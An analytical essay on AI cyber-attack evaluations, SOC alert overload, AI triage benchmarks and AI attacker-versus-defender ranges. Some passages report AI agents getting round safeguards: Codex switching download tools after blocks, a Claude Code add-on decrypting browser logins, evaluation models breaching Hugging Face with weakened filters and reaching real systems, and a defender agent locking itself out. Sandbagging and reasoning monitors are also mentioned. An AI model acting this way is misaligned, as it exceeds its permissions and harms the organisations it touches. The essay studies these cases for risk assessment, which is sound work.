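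If seven people investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts in an eight-hour day, they have about two minutes for each one. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), from the training organisation SANS Institute, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 alerts a day would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. Few organisations have that many. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common size for a security operations centre (SOC) is 2 to 10 people, and that 79% of SOCs run around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes more than four full-time staff, so a team of ten has about two people on duty at a time.

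Vectra AI sells detection tools, and companies that sell security products paid for the Ponemon survey and the SANS paper, so the companies behind all three sources had some reason to look for a big problem. The Vectra AI and Ponemon figures are also self-reported rather than taken from system logs. An unread alert isn't necessarily a missed attack, as the logging notices at the supercomputing centre show. Still, it seems unlikely that teams of this size could read every alert.

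If the surveys are roughly right, teams with more alerts than they can handle don't build up an endless backlog, as they would in the simple queue. They leave some alerts unread, so a human may never see an attack. If analysts read a random 37% of alerts, an attack that set off one alert would go unseen 63% of the time, and an attack that set off five would go unseen about 10% of the time. But analysts don't choose at random, because they learn which rules usually produce meaningless alerts, and all five alerts may come from a rule that everyone ignores.

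### A company's own AI agents

AI can add to the alerts even when nobody is attacking. *When AI agents look like attackers* (Sophos, July 2026) examines seven days of records from the security firm's Windows protection software. Ordinary coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, set off rules that Sophos had written to catch intruders. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56% of the cases in which the software blocked an agent, counted per machine.

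In one example, a browsing add-on for Claude Code decrypted login data stored in the user's browser, almost certainly to automate a web session. In another, Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows program that intruders often misuse for downloads. After Sophos's software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to another program that intruders also misuse. Trying another method after a block used to be a good sign of a live attacker rather than a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

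Sophos gives shares of rule hits rather than numbers of alerts, and describes the shift as "not large yet". *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives alert numbers, and reads like a security vendor's review of its customers' data. Of about 16.9 million alerts, 73,000 (0.43%) came from the use of AI tools. Their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. About 94% of the 73,000 were harmless, and 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, were real attacks.

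Coding agents account for 0.43% of alerts, too few to overload security teams yet. They probably affect analysts' judgement more than the volume of alerts. An analyst who has closed fifty credential alerts caused by a colleague's coding agent will expect the next one to be harmless. Sophos has already adjusted one old rule so that agents trigger fewer false alarms. Changes like this reduce the load, but they may also make it easier for an intruder who behaves like a coding agent to go unnoticed.

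### AI can do triage too

A company could also use AI to read alerts, and it can add copies of an agent far more quickly than it can hire analysts. But in April 2026 the evidence that this would work looked poor. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events without hints. The attacks came from a collection of 106 recorded procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average.

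The press reported 46% for the same model. TechIntelPro's *Simbian benchmark finds frontier LLMs fail at cyber defense* (2026) explains this as the average share of evidence detected per tactic, a category of attacker behaviour such as credential theft. This average gives a tactic with three events as much weight as one with three thousand, which would explain why the two figures differ. On either measure, the model found less than half of the evidence. Simbian, which made the benchmark, also sells an AI product for SOCs that it says is 95% accurate in use, so it benefits if other companies' models do badly on their own.

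The result is a weak guide to AI triage at the end of 2026, because newer models have overtaken every model tested and searching raw logs without a starting point is harder than judging an alert that a rule has already raised. In July, *Beyond Success Rate* tested newer models on guided questions about two recorded incidents, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points. That score probably overstates the model's ability, because the data have been public since 2017 and some models could answer a substantial share of the questions without looking at the logs.

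*SIR-Bench* (2026) is closer to the real task. Its agent recognised 97.1% of true attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. Experienced analysts under time pressure typically manage 85–90% and 70–80%, though these ranges come from general operational data, not from the same test. Even the agent's modest 73.4% would greatly shorten the queue. A team that can deal with 100 alerts a day but receives 110 false alarms has a backlog that never stops growing. If AI closed 73.4% of those false alarms, about 29 a day would be left, and the team would finish each in about 20 minutes on average, including the wait. The remaining alerts would probably be harder, but even if each took three times as much work, the average would be about six hours and the backlog would not keep growing.

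The agent's design seems to matter a great deal. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded company activity and had agents triage 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. Five common agent designs, all using the same model, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. When a search for related activity found nothing, the agents tended to treat this as a reason to close the alert. This would be a bigger problem in a real company, where, as Antipov notes, some servers have the wrong time and others stopped sending logs long ago. Asking an agent to check its own work didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

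The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system also applies stricter standards of evidence for closing an alert. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The experiment is good evidence that common agent designs can fail badly, but rather weak evidence that the new design would catch a quiet intruder. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from just two rules about failed requests to a web server, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either. Somebody who knew this could have forwarded only the alerts from those two rules and missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms and no AI. Only two alerts concerned an attacker gaining higher privileges, the kind of step a SOC most needs to catch. Tsegai and colleagues also designed the new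 system after studying the other agents' failures on the same alerts.

### Results from people at work

The best controlled evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft researcher's study of a Microsoft product. It randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to sort suspicious emails with or without the agent. Those who had it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Most of this gain came from letting the agent close emails it classified as harmless, so analysts didn't have to read them. The 6.5-fold gain also depends on the agent making no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain was about threefold.

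Bono also deliberately gave some malicious emails a false "harmless" verdict. Analysts who could see the verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. A human check on an AI's decision to close an alert may therefore add less safety than it appears to. Processing alerts faster won't help against an attacker who can find out what the agent labels harmless.

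Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant in a working university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports, and a person made every decision. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts over about three months, and the researchers estimate that it saved the heaviest users 30–50% of their time per alert. Saving 30% on every alert would raise a team's capacity from 100 alerts a day to about 143, enough to handle 110 comfortably. But the analysts chose which alerts to use it on, the comparison relied on their estimates of how long the work took by hand, and the study had no control group.

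The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The assistant often lacked local knowledge. For example, it was unsure about 15 alerts for a certain kind of network tunnel. The analysts closed those alerts as harmless because students at the university set up such tunnels all the time.

Many SOCs are not yet set up to get these benefits. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of SOCs used some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow.

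### Has it happened?

No one seems to have published a measurement of AI attacks overwhelming a real security operations center (SOC). Measuring this would require a SOC's records of how long alerts waited before and during a campaign, and companies rarely release those.

The closest evidence comes from interviews in October 2026, during a wave of AI-assisted attacks and newly discovered software flaws. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the head of incident response at the security firm Palo Alto Networks said demand had risen by double digits in six weeks. Investigations that one consultant could once handle now needed 5 to 20 people, and the firm's subcontractors had no capacity left. At another firm, Armadin, staff spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work.

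These people were clearly overloaded, but companies call most of them in after a break-in, or to ask whether a new flaw affects their systems, and few were SOC analysts working through alerts. Sabin gives no figures for alerts or waiting times, and much of the work came from newly discovered flaws, not from attacks. So the idea that AI attacks will get past SOCs by overloading them is still an inference. It is reasonable, since many teams already leave alerts unread, but the size of the effect is unknown and AI triage could shrink it.

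Testers could measure part of the effect of alert overload on a cyber range by running the same attack against the same defenders several times, adding more background alerts each time, and recording how long containment takes. Tsegai and colleagues have shown how to replay recorded activity to produce a realistic stream of alerts. Human and AI defenders might give quite different results, because a company can pay for twice as many copies of an agent within minutes but can't double the staff of its SOC overnight.

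## When defenders make mistakes or their tools are turned against them

Too many alerts can leave a company no better protected than if it had no security team. The formula used so far rules out its being worse protected, because the attacker gets past step *i* with probability *s*ᵢ × (1 − *d*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ), and the second factor is never above 1.

That conclusion assumes that *s*ᵢ, the chance that the attacker's technique works, is no higher with a defender than without one. Hardening lowers this chance, but defenders also install powerful software, create accounts and leave records, and an intruder may be able to use any of these. If this raises *s*ᵢ enough, a test without defenders understates the danger even to a defended network.

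Most failures of defence are more ordinary and affect *d* or *r*. They reduce how much an analyst should lower an undefended success rate, but they can't justify raising it. Some also cause damage themselves, which counts towards expected harm even if the attacker gains nothing from it.

### What the software misses

EDR products mostly compare activity on a machine with rules that describe known techniques, and older studies found large gaps in those rules. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study in which Virkud and colleagues examined the rules of three vendors, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. The rules covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. A product with a rule for a technique could still miss some real attacks that used it. Karantzas and Patsakis had earlier run four simulated attacks against eleven commercial products,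 most of which neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

If a defender has a 5% chance of stopping an attack at each of 32 steps, an attacker whose techniques always work succeeds 19% of the time. If the defender's rules cover only every second step, the attacker runs that risk 16 times and succeeds 44% of the time. The undefended test still overstates the danger, but by a factor of 2.3 instead of 5. (Half of a catalogue isn't the same as half of an attack, since attackers use some techniques far more than others.)

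Newer results suggest that security products now more often fail to stop an attack they have noticed than fail to notice it. In Prinos and Brush's own experiment, Microsoft's product reacted to most of the attack events but prevented few of them. That experiment tested only one product in one laboratory, but Prinos and Brush also cite a possible general explanation. Shen and colleagues analyzed about 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors and concluded that products split an attack into separate alerts about single steps. One such alert rarely provides enough evidence for the software to act.

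Companies also have good reasons to limit what their own security software does. Microsoft advises customers to start every blocking rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and to watch it for 30 days before switching it on, because the rule might stop the company's own programs from working. One of Microsoft's products has more than 100 basic settings, and a company can safely change only a limited number in each cycle. A customer that follows this advice could therefore have many rules that detect an intruder without blocking it.

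A defender can also miss the whole attack. This happened in 3 of the 10 runs on the enterprise network in *Synthetic APTs*, the follow-up study by Balassone and colleagues, even though the attackers made little attempt to hide their scanning and password guessing.

### The defenders' own software as a way in

For that study, Balassone and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 profiles of five well-known hacking groups linked to the Russian, Chinese and North Korean governments. Using each profile, it attacked two networks, once with Opus 4.6 defending and once with the smaller alias2-mini. The defender got a 30-minute head start, and each run lasted about six hours.

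| Network | Defender | Machines taken over in each of five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6, 3, 4, 2, 8 | 4.6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 12, 6, 11, 10, 10 | 9.8 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.4 |

The split between the networks was slightly less clean than the paper's count of ten defeats on the enterprise network and none on the military one. The researchers define a compromise as control of the central accounts or of at least three machines, but they counted one enterprise run as a compromise when the attacker held only two firewalls. They counted a military run with two lost machines as a successful defence because the attacker got in after the defender's session had ended. Another military run was a draw in which the attacker crashed the range's console. The difference between the networks is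 still huge, and the researchers attribute it to how the networks were laid out. The military network had strict barriers between its parts, while an intruder on the enterprise network could move around easily using passwords unchanged since installation.

In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attacker took over the software that the defenders used to inspect and control their machines. The hacking groups' profiles contained no instructions to do this. Such software is an obvious target because it can run commands with full rights on every machine it manages, and those commands look like an administrator's normal work. In one run, the attacker controlled the central accounts within 84 minutes and took over eight machines, and Opus 4.6 never detected the attack. In another, the attacker searched more than 48,000 security alerts for the names of user accounts.

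The software belonged to the range, and the range's designers had left the preset passwords in place. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on the same network with no defender, the attacker took over the software in that run as well. These runs therefore don't show that the defenders gave the attacker a tool that an undefended network wouldn't contain.

Balassone and colleagues' two sessions without a defender ended with 6 and 11 machines lost. Compared with those sessions, the Opus 4.6 defender probably helped and alias2-mini probably didn't, but two sessions are a small baseline and the later attackers had different instructions. The researchers conclude that changing the preset passwords on the security tools was the most useful thing any defender did.

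AISI's range The Last Ones had no defensive software, so its success rates don't cover attacks that use such software as a way in. "Undefended" can mean a network without security software or one whose security software nobody watches. The second may be common, since the British survey found far more businesses with some monitoring than with a formal incident response plan. A firm that buys a powerful management tool, leaves the preset password on it and never looks at it again has given attackers another way in and has nobody watching for its use. A test on a range without the tool could understate the danger to such a firm. It could also overstate the danger, since some security software blocks attacks even if nobody reads the alerts.

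More direct evidence of defenders helping attackers comes from passwords left exposed as the defenders worked. In one of the enterprise runs, Opus 4.6 sent the Windows workstations a hardening script that left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. In the defended enterprise run of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Opus 4.6 changed passwords across the network but not on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands. The attacker got into the monitoring system and read a new administrator password there. The attacker that read the defender's instructions on a shared computer used the passwords in them to bypass all the hardening.

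None of those passwords would have existed on a network without a defender. But in the first two cases the attacker ended up with six machines, no more than in either undefended session, so the defender's mistakes seem to have undone only some of its good work. The third case resulted partly from how the experiment was set up.

### Fast detection and the wrong response

The clearest failure was alias2-mini's defence of the same enterprise network in the earlier study. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but the times they report, about 20 minutes and about two hours, make it about six times faster. The faster detection did not help. The model started 66 agents in parallel, and most of them worked on tasks unrelated to the attacker's route. None of the 66 changed the passwords that the attacker was using.

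Four hours in, an agent responsible for hardening turned off password logins on the defender's own computer without first setting up another way to log in, which permanently locked the defender out. The attacker finished with 11 of the 13 machines it had found, as many as in the attacker's better undefended session.

The lockout probably didn't cause the defeat. The attacker had taken the central accounts after 1 hour 44 minutes, well before the defender locked itself out. The defender's response had been ineffective from the start, and the lockout only made this permanent. The researchers also note that they had developed the defender's instructions on Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them for the smaller model.

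A similar mistake improved another defender's score. On the 30-machine MHBench network, a defender protecting one web server set it to refuse all connections before adding any exceptions, and so locked itself out. The attacker couldn't reach the server either, and captured 18 flags, compared with 20 or 21 when the defender protected a different single machine. The score counted only flags, so it again rewarded a defender for taking a website offline. Balassone and colleagues also report a run in which Opus 4.6 caused five incidents itself by hardening too aggressively.

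### Putting a price on disruption

Some studies of incident response try to capture this by charging the defender for the disruption it causes. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* gives every machine three ratings from 1 to 5, for the confidentiality of its data (*C*), the integrity of its data (*I*) and its availability to users (*A*). At each moment of the exercise,

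cost = Σ (*C* + *I*) over machines the attacker has taken + Σ *A* over machines the defender has shut down + Σ ½*A* over machines the defender has cut off from the rest of the network

The total for a two-hour attack is the sum of these costs over time, so a takeover or a shutdown costs more the earlier it happens.

This gives a rule for when to act on a doubtful alert. Take a machine with *C* = 4, *I* = 3 and *A* = 5 (invented ratings). The penalty per time step is 7 for losing it, 5 for shutting it down and 2.5 for cutting it off. If a shutdown would save the machine, it is worthwhile only when the probability *p* that the alert is real satisfies 7*p* > 5, which means *p* is above 71%. For cutting the machine off, 36% is enough, but few alerts on a real network are anywhere near that reliable.

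The researchers ran this exercise on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated staff, whose ordinary work set off false alarms. They used two versions of an automated attacker, a narrow one that headed straight for one server and a wide-ranging one that explored the network. The table gives the average total cost with the staff at work, with the part that came from the attack itself in brackets.

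| Defender | Narrow attacker | Wide-ranging attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 (2,883) | 10,875 (10,875) |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 (1,479) | 12,157 (2,050) |
| Trained agent | 13,205 (1,435) | 14,270 (1,815) |
| Agent trained to expect some false alarms | 5,812 (1,655) | 8,597 (3,032) |
| Experienced people | 2,956 (2,141) | 2,875 (1,806) |

Every defender reduced the damage from the attack. By that measure alone, an undefended test overstates the danger in all eight of this table's comparisons with a defender, and the most aggressive agent ranks at or near the top. When disruption is also counted, that agent is the worst choice against either attacker, and no defender did better against the narrow attacker than doing nothing. Against the wide-ranging attacker, the human defenders cut the combined damage and disruption by almost three quarters.

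Most of the harm came from false alarms. Against the narrow attacker, the better of the two trained agents caused disruption measured at 1,541 when the simulated staff were absent and 4,157 when they were at work.

These results depend heavily on the ratings, which an outside party supplied. Against the narrow attacker with staff at work, damage from the attack would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the better trained agent to be worth having, but only 10% more for the human defenders. A hospital and a weapons laboratory could reasonably choose different weights. The defenders also had only two crude options, shutting a machine down or disconnecting it, and could never remove the attacker from its starting machine. A real team could disable a stolen account, which usually disrupts much less. Only five people took part, three against the narrow attacker and two against the other.

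Even so, the exercise shows that the answer can depend on what "danger" means. A defender can lower an attacker's success rate while increasing the total harm to the company.

### Outages without an attacker

Defensive work can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. In November 2026 a string of technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that the latest outages were linked or that an attack had caused them.

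The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to security work. Its internal network for classified information began failing on 17 November. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency told staff to stagger their arrivals and closed its headquarters to most employees by the evening. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the failure on patching, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* traces it to patches for flaws in the programming language PHP.

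It is less clear that haste or AI was to blame. In ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), Clayton says that AI has made it easier to find vulnerabilities and that things like this happen when organisations take systems down to patch them. He doesn't say that the NSA rushed, and the agency spoke of scheduled routine maintenance. Senator Mark Warner described enormous pressure to patch flaws immediately and often all at once, but he was talking about companies and agencies in general. Matishak adds that nobody has said publicly whether AI or a person found the flaw.

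So the episode is good evidence that patching can disrupt even an organisation with plenty of security expertise, but only weak evidence of how much disruption AI is causing. If AI keeps increasing the number of urgent patches, estimates of expected harm should include the resulting outages, and no test of an attacking agent will include them. Outages may also do harm indirectly, because an organisation that has just lost its network to a patch has a reason to test the next one for longer, and attackers can use the flaw it fixes in the meantime.

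### Investigators whom the safety filters stopped

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

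AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, but the response was harder. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and the intrusion came to light when the system connected several of them. To find out what the intruder had touched, investigators had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

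The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

Hugging Face didn't know at the time which model the attacker was using. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI then said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the breach. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for an evaluation, so the attacking models had weakened filters while the investigators faced filters at full strength.

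It is hard to say how much harm the filters did, because Hugging Face doesn't report how long they held up the investigation or whether the intruder gained anything from the delay. The company also had the expertise and hardware to run a large open model, which many victims wouldn't have. It says its experience is no argument against safety measures on commercial models, and that seems right, since the same filters hinder criminals who rely on those models. It advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

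AISI switches off the attacker's safeguards to find out what a model can do. If testers add an AI defender and switch off its safeguards too, they will overstate *r* for any company that depends on ordinary commercial access. A fair test of a company would give each side the safeguards it would face in practice.

Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that the company thought it could improve its weekend response, though it doesn't say that the weekend slowed it down in July.

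### Easier with a defender than without

When defenders miss alerts, are blocked from investigating or misdirect their response, the network is at worst as easy to attack as it would be without them. A defended network is easier to attack than an undefended one only if the defence gives the attacker something new and that gain outweighs the risk of getting caught.

An example shows how large the gain would have to be. Suppose an attacker completes a 32-step attack 30% of the time without a defender, as Claude Mythos Preview first did on The Last Ones, and the technical difficulty is spread evenly over the steps. A defender with a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each step cuts the success rate to about 6%. Now suppose that after eight steps the attacker gets one chance to take over the defenders' management software. If it succeeds, the attack is complete, and if it fails, the attacker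 carries on as before.

| Chance of taking over the software | Attacker's overall success rate |
|---|---|
| No such software | 6% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 56% | 30% |
| 80% | 40% |

Below 56%, the software only reduces the benefit of having a defender, but above that the company would be safer with no defender and no software. The example favours the attacker, because the attempt carries no extra risk of detection and one success is enough to complete the attack. Attackers took over the management software in 80% of the enterprise runs in *Synthetic APTs*, but that network still used the software's preset password. A company that changes the password should be well below 56%.

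A poorly secured management tool could make a watched network easier to attack, but neither *Synthetic APTs* nor *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows this happening, because neither included a run without the security software. Testers would need three versions of the same network: one with no security software, one with the software but nobody watching, and one with both the software and a defender. Comparing the first two would show how much the software itself helps or hinders the attacker, and comparing the last two would show the effect of detection and response.

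AISI has left monitoring and response for a later version of Zero Energy. If it adds the monitoring tools together with the people or agents who use them, the attacking agents will face a defender and gain a new target, and a single success rate won't separate the two effects.

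## Which error matters for which decision

A test without a defender gives one success rate for one network. People usually use that rate to make decisions about many networks, some monitored by defenders and some not. Whether the rate overstates or understates the danger depends on which networks they apply it to and what they count as harm.

### One success rate for everybody

Suppose a country has 100,000 organisations, of which 20% are watched. Attackers using a new model try each one once, and succeed 60% of the time on unwatched targets and 6% of the time on watched ones. These numbers are invented, but a tenfold gap is plausible, since a defender with a 7% chance of stopping the attack at each of 32 steps would produce it.

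The attackers break into 48,000 unwatched organisations and 1,200 watched ones, a total of 49,200, or about 49% of all organisations. An analyst who applies the undefended rate of 60% to everyone predicts 60,000 break-ins, about a fifth too many. An analyst who applies 6% to everyone, to correct for the test's lack of defenders, makes a much worse estimate of 6,000, about an eighth of the true number.

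Now suppose that a break-in costs one unit at an unwatched organisation and 100 units at a watched one. The true loss is then 168,000 units, of which the watched organisations bear 120,000. Applying 60% to everyone gives 1,248,000 units, more than seven times too high. Applying 6% to everyone gives 124,800, about a quarter too low, so the correction helps in this case.

The table shows how the two errors change with the inputs. It uses expected loss, which is equivalent to counting break-ins when every break-in causes the same loss.

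| Assumptions | Applying 60% to everyone | Applying 6% to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal losses, 20% watched | 1.2 times too high | 8.2 times too low |
| Watched losses 13 times larger | 3.2 times too high | 3.1 times too low |
| Watched losses 100 times larger | 7.4 times too high | 1.3 times too low |
| Same, but only 3% watched | 3.1 times too high | 3.2 times too low |
| Same as the 100-times row, but attackers really succeed 30% of the time on watched targets | 1.9 times too high | 5.2 times too low |

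In every row the two errors multiply to ten, apart from rounding, because 60% is ten times 6%, so shrinking one error enlarges the other. The two errors are equal when a watched break-in costs about 13 times as much as an unwatched one. The real ratio may well be higher. The average large Canadian business spends about 55 times as much on recovery as the average small one, though that figure depends on how often incidents happen as well as how much each one costs.

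The bottom row matters most for valuable targets. Attackers might succeed 30% of the time on watched networks because the security operations center is overloaded, or because the agent finishes before anybody reacts. If losses there are 100 times larger, applying the 6% rate to everyone becomes the bigger mistake once the true rate on watched targets passes about 17%. Only a test with defenders can show whether a model's success rate on those targets is above or below 17%.

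Applying 60% to everyone never gives too low an answer in the table, and it can't as long as 60% is right for unwatched targets and each target faces one attempt. If attackers get three tries at each unwatched organisation, they break into 94% of them, and the total rises to about 76,000 break-ins instead of the predicted 60,000. If the test network was harder to break into than a typical small company's and the true unwatched rate is 90%, the total is about 73,000. Either change makes the undefended test understate the number of break-ins, but not the loss when watched break-ins cost 100 times as much.

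So the test leaves out most of what decides the answer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make this criticism of hacking benchmarks in general in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They point out that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. A benchmark covers the hazard and part of the frequency estimate, since people are more likely to use a capable tool. It doesn't measure whether criminals will want the tool or how much damage they could do with it.

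Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, even though language models seemed ideal for it because they write fluent emails cheaply and in any quantity. An industry group saw a sudden fall that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, researchers measured the wrong skill when they tested how convincing a model's emails were.

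Their point about method holds up better than their doubts about adoption. They wrote in early 2025, and by November 2026 the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, with incidents in several sectors. Martin adds that the attackers' current favourite tool is Artex, a framework reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The missing inputs can raise an estimate as well as lower it, as the example of three tries at each unwatched target shows.

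### Why failure can be more informative than success

If defenders only ever make attacks harder, a model's success rate against an undefended network is an upper limit on its success rate against the same network with a defender. Failure to take over the undefended network is therefore evidence that the model can't take over the defended one either. If the model often succeeds without a defender, its success rate with one could still be anywhere below that limit.

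A developer can use a test without defenders to argue that a model is safe. Goemans and colleagues (2024) set out a cyber "inability" safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe because it lacks the skills to do serious harm by hacking. The missing defender helps this kind of argument because the model fails even though the test is easier than a real attack.

How much the failures prove depends first on how many there are. By the 95% standard used earlier for Zero Energy, twelve failures in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. Lowering that upper limit below 1% takes about 370 failures in a row. Even at a 1% success rate, attackers who tried each of the 80,000 unwatched organisations in the example once would break into 800 of them.

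The premise about defenders is not quite true, because the passwords they leave exposed and the management tools they secure badly can help an intruder. But no experiment has yet shown a network being compromised more often with a defender than without one. The argument has bigger weaknesses that don't depend on this premise.

A test may not bring out the model's best performance. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, citing Goemans and colleagues, describe benchmarks as proxy tasks that only estimate what an attacker could do. A criminal may build better software for connecting the model to its tools than the testers used. The test's budget can also limit performance. AISI stopped its April runs at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), when Claude Mythos Preview was still improving. A model might also underperform deliberately. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a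 review of the field, points to research on whether the behaviour that testers observe reflects a model's underlying ability.

The ceiling's other weakness is that it applies only to the network in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but it was one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a real company with AI-assisted monitoring. The stronger, unreleased model may have done the difficult parts, and the two networks had little in common. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from Zero Energy that GPT-5.6 Sol posed no danger to real companies.

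A failure also doesn't show which skill was missing. AISI built its Cooling Tower range around operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed on the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Tests are no longer the only evidence of whether AI attacks succeed on real networks. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents show that the ability carries over to systems outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence about well-watched systems, because exposed passwords are the sort of opening found on neglected ones.

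### Releasing a model

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the "Critical" threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity and with no human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The other criterion is the ability to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

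OpenAI published this on 7 August 2026, the day after it decided that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it was still developing. This cautious standard fits the one-sided inference well. A company that acts unless it can show that a model lacks the capability doesn't need proof that the model would beat a SOC, because success in an undefended test is enough to keep the company from ruling out the danger.

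Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release. The company also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can trigger an interruption. These internal measures make sense after a summer in which evaluations led to break-ins.

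By November, OpenAI was rating GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical outright. According to Constantin, AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models. The results are mainly relevant to the second criterion.

Irregular's results are better evidence about zero-days, but they are mixed. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in real products. One let it run commands on a server through the latest version of a widely used database. Another let an app alter text messages on an up-to-date phone. A third was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. The model solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still none in the top grade. Flaws in a database and a phone fall some way short of "many hardened real-world critical systems". But a model needs to meet only one of the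 two criteria, so this shortfall doesn't overturn the rating.

Neither criterion mentions a SOC, and whether that is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. Releasing a model gives attackers everywhere access to it at once, and most of the organisations they could attack are unmonitored. A threshold that leaves out monitoring is therefore about right if the aim is to limit the total number of break-ins. If the aim is to prevent a few catastrophes at well-guarded institutions, it will trigger too early, when the model can get through an institution's hardened systems but perhaps not past the staff defending them.

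The safeguards that AISI switched off probably matter more to a release decision than the missing defender. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made the same request ten times and each refusal were independent, Astra would have a 59% chance of complying at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol would almost certainly do so. However, repeated attempts can become harder because OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. A provider that monitors its customers can therefore make a failed attempt reduce the chance of later success, much as a defender monitoring a network can.

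Nobody monitors open models this way, which run on the attacker's own machines. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that, according to AISI, open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. If the gap holds, withholding a model or restricting access to it gives defenders about half a year, which is useful if they use the time to fix their systems.

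### Protecting small organisations

Leaving defenders out of a test causes no error for a firm that has nobody monitoring its systems. Lowering the AI's measured success rate to account for a security operations center the firm doesn't have would only mislead.

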